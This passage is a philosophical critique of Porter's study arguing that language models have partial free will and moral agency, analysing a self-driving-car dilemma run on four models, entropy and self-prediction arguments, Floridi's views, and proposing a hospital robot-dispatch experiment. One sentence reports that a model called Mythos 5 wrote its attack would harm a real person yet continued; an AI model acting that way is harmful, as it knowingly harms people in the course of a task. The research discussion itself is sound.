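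Cummins and colleagues reply in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, even if the model has nothing like a self. Lehr and colleagues, in their *Reply to Cummins et al*, deny that they treat the model as human and offer new data.

The critics have a point, because the two instructions differed in wording as well as in whether they offered a choice. GPT-4o was also trained on a great deal of text by and about people who stand by their choices, so it could reproduce the pattern without representing itself as having chosen. Researchers could learn more by putting another author's essay into GPT-4o's side of the conversation, after the offer of a choice. If its ratings shifted just as much, it would be responding to the transcript rather than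 to any memory of choosing.

Even if GPT-4o has something like a self, the result is hardly a sign of good judgement. GPT-4o wrote its essay on Putin because somebody found that kind of essay more useful. It then became more consistent with the essay, although writing it had provided no new evidence about him.

### Lower entropy and better answers

Porter defines self-referential processing as looking back on one's own states, decisions and outputs, and says that Shannon's information theory predicts self-correction. Shannon's theory doesn't predict that any system will correct itself, but we could try to complete the argument using entropy. When a model reviews its verdicts and removes the inconsistencies, its choices become less uncertain. Self-modelling would then support free will by reducing entropy.

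However, a system can have very low entropy without any self-model. A program that prints "spare the pedestrians" whatever we ask it has 0 bits of output entropy and never deliberates. It also has no alternatives on List's account, so if free will requires alternatives, reducing entropy to zero would eliminate free will.

A better version of the claim would separate useful variation from the rest. If A is a system's answer and R is the set of facts that ought to matter, then

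H(A) = I(A; R) + H(A | R)

The first term on the right is the variation that follows the reasons, and the second is the variation that remains once we know the reasons, whether it comes from chance or from irrelevant details. A system improves if it reduces the second term without losing the first. Suppose a program decides whether to deliver each of the hospital's bottles, half of which contain poison, and is right nine times in ten. It then reviews its decisions and changes its policy.

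| Program | Entropy of its answers | Information from the contents | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| After deciding always to withhold | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After learning to read every label correctly | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The worst policy reduces output entropy the most, and the best policy does not reduce it. As with the crossed wires, we still have to say which answers are right.

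The improvement also has to come from the self-model. Suppose one label in five is blurred, and the program is always right about clear labels but guesses at blurred ones and gets half of them right, so its error rate is 10%. If it represented its own uncertainty, it could send the blurred bottles to a nurse, who always identifies them correctly, and its errors would fall to zero. If we scrambled its uncertainty signal so that it sent a random fifth of the bottles to the nurse, errors would fall only to 8%. The difference of 8 percentage points is due to the program's knowledge of its own uncertainty.

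This knowledge needn't be private, since anyone can see that a label is blurred. The program benefits because it represents its own limits and acts on them. Such self-modelling can make a system more responsive to reasons, which matters to compatibilists such as Fischer and Ravizza. But it doesn't give the system new alternatives or the knowledge that poisoning patients is wrong.

### Predictions that a system can defy

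Binder and colleagues tested each prediction in a separate conversation, so the model that acted had not seen what it was supposed to do. Showing it the prediction could have changed the result. Suppose a robot has to turn left or right, and we program it to do the opposite of whatever prediction we show it. Let f(p) be what it does after seeing prediction p. The prediction is correct only if

f(p) = p

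But f(left) = right and f(right) = left, so any prediction we show the robot will be wrong, no matter how much we know about it or how fast our computers are.

We might try showing the robot a probability instead. If we tell it that it will turn left with probability q, and it responds by turning left with probability 1 − q, then a forecast of one half is correct. But this forecast doesn't help, because it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. Another robot might always turn left when q is one half or less, and always turn right when q is greater. No probability we show this robot can be correct.

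The same problem can arise when the prediction comes from the system itself. If a model forecasts its own choice and tends to respond to the forecast by choosing something else, the forecast will usually be wrong, however good the self-model is. A failed self-prediction therefore doesn't always mean that the system lacks self-knowledge.

The robot's behaviour is fully determined by causes that include what we show it, so our inability to show it a correct prediction doesn't mean that it is free. If an engineer shows it the word "left" and writes "right" in a sealed envelope, the hidden prediction will be correct every time. The limit applies only to predictions that we share with the system before it acts. A lamp could have the same property, though it has no self-model and makes no choices. Suppose a sensor switches the lamp off when we hold up a white card, which predicts that it will be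 on, and switches it on when we hold up a black card, which predicts that it will be off. Either prediction we show it will then be wrong.

Being able to defy a prediction isn't necessary for freedom either. If someone tells a good nurse that she will help the patient who has just collapsed, she will help him, because the prediction gives her no reason not to. Likewise, if List's friends told him before the waiter arrived that he would order a soft drink, he would probably still order one.

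## An argument that joins Shannon, Dennett and Floridi, and its experiment

Porter gives self-evaluation a central place in an argument that language models have some free will and moral agency. Most of the rest comes from Shannon, Dennett and Floridi:

1. Language models process information in Shannon's sense, which lets them adapt their decisions to new inputs. (Shannon)
2. A system has compatibilist free will if it deliberates rationally, keeps its decisions in line with its values and responds to reasons. (Dennett)
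3. Agency and moral responsibility come in degrees and don't require consciousness. (Floridi)
4. A system has more of both if it can evaluate and correct its own decisions. (Porter's own addition)
5. Language models deliberate, follow values, respond to reasons and evaluate themselves. (Porter's experiment)
6. Language models therefore have some free will and some moral agency.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since Porter describes current models only as "partial moral agents". But Porter also hopes that developing these capacities will produce systems "worthy of moral consideration". That is a claim about moral patients, and nothing in the list supports it.

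### Pedestrians against a mother

Porter tested ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus, which were leading models in 2024. Each model had to decide for a self-driving car that could either kill two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. It rated both options from −100 (extremely undesirable) to +100 (extremely desirable) and then chose one. All four models chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter told them that the passenger was their mother, all four chose to kill the pedestrians instead.

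Porter then added pedestrians until each model changed its decision, and repeated the test with friends pleading. Finally, Porter asked each model to review its decisions, identify inconsistencies and recalibrate its moral framework if necessary. All four reported inconsistencies.

| Model | Pedestrians needed to outweigh its mother | With friends pleading | Disagreed with earlier decisions | Proposed recalibrating |
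|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 | 500 | Yes | No |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 | No | No |

Every tipping point rose when friends pleaded, so they were presumably pleading for the mother. With their pleading, Claude Sonnet's tipping point was a hundred times as many pedestrians as o1-preview's.

Four of the 32 ratings fall outside the scale. ChatGPT-4 and o1-preview each gave one rating of −105, and o1-preview also gave −150 and −175. o1-preview's ratings follow a pattern that Porter doesn't mention. With its mother in the car, it rated the deaths of two pedestrians at −70, three at −105 and five at −175, which is always −35 per pedestrian. It rated its mother's death at −100, so it took at least three pedestrians to outweigh her. After the friends pleaded, it rated her death at −150, so it took at least five.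 The model seems to have left the scale because it was doing consistent arithmetic, which is probably the best evidence of deliberation in the study.

The other ratings are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet rated killing two pedestrians at −80 when the passenger was a stranger and at +20 when she was its mother, as if the deaths had become desirable. It may have been rating the whole choice, including the rescue of its mother. ChatGPT-4 rated killing ten pedestrians as slightly less bad than killing eight. In the round with ten, it rated both options −100 and sacrificed its mother, so it must have chosen on some basis other than the ratings.

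The exact wording of the prompts is also unclear. In the methods section, Porter describes option A as sacrificing the passenger and option B as sacrificing the pedestrians, but the results reverse these labels. The labels in the results are almost certainly right, because otherwise the models would have chosen to kill two pedestrians to save a stranger, but to sacrifice their own mothers to save two pedestrians. But if the labels were also mixed up in the prompts, some ratings may belong to the wrong option.

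Porter reports setting the temperature to zero, but for o1-preview this was apparently impossible. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1* quotes the company's guide, which fixed the temperature at 1. A developer in another thread, *Where can I get a clear schema to the parameters*, reports an error message that o1 "doesn't use temperature". This mistake need not undermine the philosophical argument, since a computer that takes its random numbers from a fixed seed is still deterministic. But a second run might have given o1-preview different tipping points, and Porter reports no repeat runs for any model.

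Porter also had limited access to how o1-preview reached its answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and showed ChatGPT users only a summary, as Willison (2024) explains in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The arithmetic is visible in the ratings, but we can't check whether the model used it to work out its tipping points or found the numbers afterwards.

### A hypothesis that is hard to refute

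Porter says in advance that decisions that stay the same whatever the prompts add would refute the hypothesis. Stating this is good practice, but the test is too easy to pass, because a device that tossed a coin in each of the four rounds would change its verdict at least once in seven runs out of eight. The models did much better than coins. All four sacrificed the stranger and then spared the mother, which four coin-tossing devices would all do only once in 256 attempts.

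The same standard is too harsh on people with firm principles. A paramedic who always saves the larger number, even when her own mother is in the car, would never change her verdict, so Porter would have to conclude that she doesn't respond to reasons.

Porter also counts changes in opposite directions as successes. If a model changes its judgement because of social pressure, Porter treats this as responding to new information. If the model later decides that the pressure influenced it too much, Porter treats that as responding to reasons. A friend's plea can contain a reason, such as that the pedestrians have time to jump clear, or it can be only pressure. Porter doesn't separate the two, so the models may have been responding to the friends' reasons or just giving in to pressure.

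A control condition would have helped. Porter could have told the models that the passenger was a stranger in a red coat, or that the friends were chatting about the weather, and checked that their verdicts stayed the same. Replacing the mother would help even more, because a language model doesn't have one. When it spares her, it may be working out what a loving son or daughter would do, without having their reason to do it.

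The evidence for cognitive dissonance is weaker still. Porter defines dissonance twice, once as "psychological discomfort" at an inconsistency and once as the inconsistency itself. If it is only the inconsistency, then a spreadsheet with two different totals for the same column has it too. If it is discomfort, Porter needs evidence of a feeling, even though the paper argues that moral agency doesn't require feelings. The evidence is what the models wrote after Porter asked them to reflect on any dissonance they had experienced, and a request worded that way makes them unlikely to report that they had none.

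Porter allowed the models to answer that they agreed with all their earlier decisions, and Claude Opus gave that answer. But Porter still reports that all four models experienced dissonance.

Even a real change of mind wouldn't show that a model felt discomfort. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) compares several psychological theories of why attitudes shift. Leon Festinger thought that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which people relieve by changing one of them. Daryl Bem thought that people infer their attitudes from what they see themselves do, with no inner conflict. The researchers built language-model agents that reasoned in these ways, and a minimal agent for comparison. The minimal agent showed no attitude change in any condition. A model that revised its verdict about its mother might be following Bem's process or Festinger's, or just doing what the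 prompt suggested.

Other researchers have studied similar questions more carefully. Lehr and colleagues used control essays, ran hundreds of trials and registered their predictions beforehand. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, Prestes (2026) put 21 prompts about introspection to five models and collected 1,050 answers, an average of ten per prompt for each model, then collected 2,100 more.

### What the borrowed theories support

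Shannon's theory contributes the least to Porter's argument, which would be just as strong without it. Language models process information in Shannon's sense, but so does a telephone exchange, and the theory leaves out meaning. Porter also never calculates an amount of information.

Dennett is much more useful to Porter, because he connected freedom with responding to reasons. A model that explains its verdict and reconsiders it is doing something like what Dennett thought special about moral agents. Porter also predicted that the models would correct themselves "without external compulsion", yet they reviewed their decisions only because Porter asked them. A friend's question can make us think again too, so this isn't a fatal problem, but it leaves open whether the models would have noticed anything wrong on their own.

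Porter's appeal to Floridi is the most doubtful. Porter cites his 2011 book, *The Philosophy of Information*, for the view that moral responsibility forms a spectrum on which artificial systems have a place. Floridi summarises that book in the preface to *The Ethics of Information*, but doesn't mention such a spectrum there. He calls humans "the only known semantic engines", that is, the only things known to handle meaning, which does little to support the case for language models.

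In *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005), a paper that became a chapter of the 2011 book, Floridi divides agents into humans, robots and zombies (biological agents much like us but without consciousness). He proposes a game in which players must infer their own state without looking inward, and argues that only self-conscious players can win the hardest version. The versions get harder, but they test for consciousness, not for degrees of responsibility.

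In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi mentions degrees of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but a system either meets his definition of a moral agent or doesn't. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* also treats responsibility as a separate question. For both reasons, Porter can't use the definition to show that language models have some responsibility. In the book's revised version of that paper, Floridi writes that it would be "ridiculous to praise or blame" an artificial agent for what it does.

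Floridi calls artificial agents free, partly because he considers them non-deterministic. Porter tried to rule out non-determinism by setting the temperature to zero. Floridi's other reason, that these agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, suits Porter better because it can be true of a deterministic system.

Floridi's idea of agency without intelligence is even harder to reconcile with Porter's claim that the models deliberate rationally. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes a lecture in which Floridi denies that AI systems do any "genuine reasoning". Porter could drop Floridi and take the idea of degrees from Chai and Railton, for example, who also distinguish levels of agency.

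### Ranking a thermostat, a dog, a model and a human

Porter uses the idea of degrees to rank four kinds of system:

| Capacity | Smart thermostat | Dog | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-responsiveness | Limited | Medium | High | High |
| Value alignment | Limited | Medium | High | High |
| Rational deliberation | Limited | Medium | High | High |
| Self-evaluation | Limited | Low | High | High |
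| Autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Capacity for moral agency | None | Low | Medium | High |

Porter tested only language models, so the other columns rest on general knowledge. The model's marks are also generous, since they match a human's in everything except autonomy and are based on one dilemma. *AI and the Relationship Between Agency, Autonomy and Moral Patiency* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion on self-evaluation, arguing that current AI systems lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires.

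Porter doesn't explain how the first five rows produce the last one. If we count "low" and "limited" as 1, "medium" as 2 and "high" as 3, the thermostat averages 1, the dog 1.8, the model 2.8 and the human 3. The model would be almost level with the human, and the dog would be close to "medium".

Taking each system's lowest mark fits the table better. The model is then "medium" because of its autonomy, and the dog is "low" because of its self-evaluation. The thermostat should be "low" too, unless "limited" means something less than "low". In the text, Porter calls the thermostat's capacity for moral agency "minimal", which isn't the same as "none".

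If the lowest mark decides the overall mark, the result depends heavily on which rows we include. For example, Keshet would give the model "none" in a row for endorsing one's own actions, so adding that row would lower the model's overall mark to "none".

We probably don't need an overall score. With separate scores like Dung's, we could record that a dog looks for food unprompted and that a language model can explain why stealing food is wrong, without deciding which is more of an agent.

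### A better experiment

Despite these flaws, Porter is right to look for capacities that we can test without first agreeing about consciousness. A stronger version of the argument needs neither Shannon nor Floridi. If free will consists largely in responding to reasons, and a language model does this across a wide range of cases, then the model has much of what free will requires. Opponents would have to reject this kind of compatibilism, add a condition such as ownership, or show that models don't really respond to reasons. Experiments can help settle whether they do. Porter asks for more precise measures and a wider range of dilemmas, and current models can also do far more than answer questions about an imaginary car.

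Suppose a language model dispatches a hospital's delivery robots. Two wards need the only free robot, and the model has to choose which ward gets it. Researchers would simulate the hospital, using realistic records with few signs of a test. Before collecting any data, they would publish their predictions, the number of runs and the cut-offs for success.

They would write 100 cases and vary four details in each. How ill the patients are and whether the model has already promised the robot to one ward ought to affect the decision, but the names of the wards and their order in the list ought to make no difference. Nurses who hadn't seen the model's decisions would confirm which details were relevant. Two options for each detail give 16 versions of a case, and running each version ten times would produce 16,000 decisions per model.

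To separate reasons from pressure, the researchers would include a doctor who begs for the robot every day, whatever her patients need. On some days she would also say that a patient had stopped breathing, and only that news should change the model's decision.

To test self-evaluation, the researchers would show the model a record of its decisions and ask whether it would change anything, without mentioning dissonance. All four of Porter's models reported inconsistencies, but a model that always answers "yes" would do the same, so only half the records would contain a contradiction. The researchers would then give new cases to copies of the model that had reviewed their decisions and to copies that had read an equally long text about something else.

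Some copies would control the robots, while others would only write where they would send the robots. This comparison matters because Mythos 5 wrote that its attack would harm a real person but continued anyway. With a model whose weights are public, researchers could also find an internal signal that tracks how ill a patient is and alter that signal without changing the records. They would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

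Finally, they would give the same cases to experienced hospital staff and to a simple program that sends the robot to whichever location has a message containing the word "urgent". The test is too easy if the program passes, and if the staff fail, either the test is too hard or the researchers are wrong about which details matter.

| Claim about the model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
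| It responds to reasons | The wards' names and order affect its decisions as much as illness and promises do |
| It doesn't just give in to pressure | Daily begging changes its decisions as often as news of an emergency |
| It can evaluate its own decisions | It reports contradictions equally often in consistent and contradictory records |
| Self-evaluation improves its decisions | Copies that reviewed their decisions do no better on new cases than copies that read something else |
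| It acts on the reasons it states | Copies that control the robots often choose differently from copies that only give answers |
| The patient's illness guides its decision | Random internal changes affect the decision as much as changes to the illness signal |

Porter also claims that free will increases with the capacity for self-evaluation, which researchers could test by comparing many models. It would count against the claim if the models that were best at finding their own contradictions responded to reasons no better than the rest. Porter's results hint slightly at this. Claude Opus revised nothing, yet its ratings were the steadiest. When the passenger changed from a stranger to its mother, its rating for killing the two pedestrians moved by only 10 points, while the other models' ratings moved by 20 to 100.
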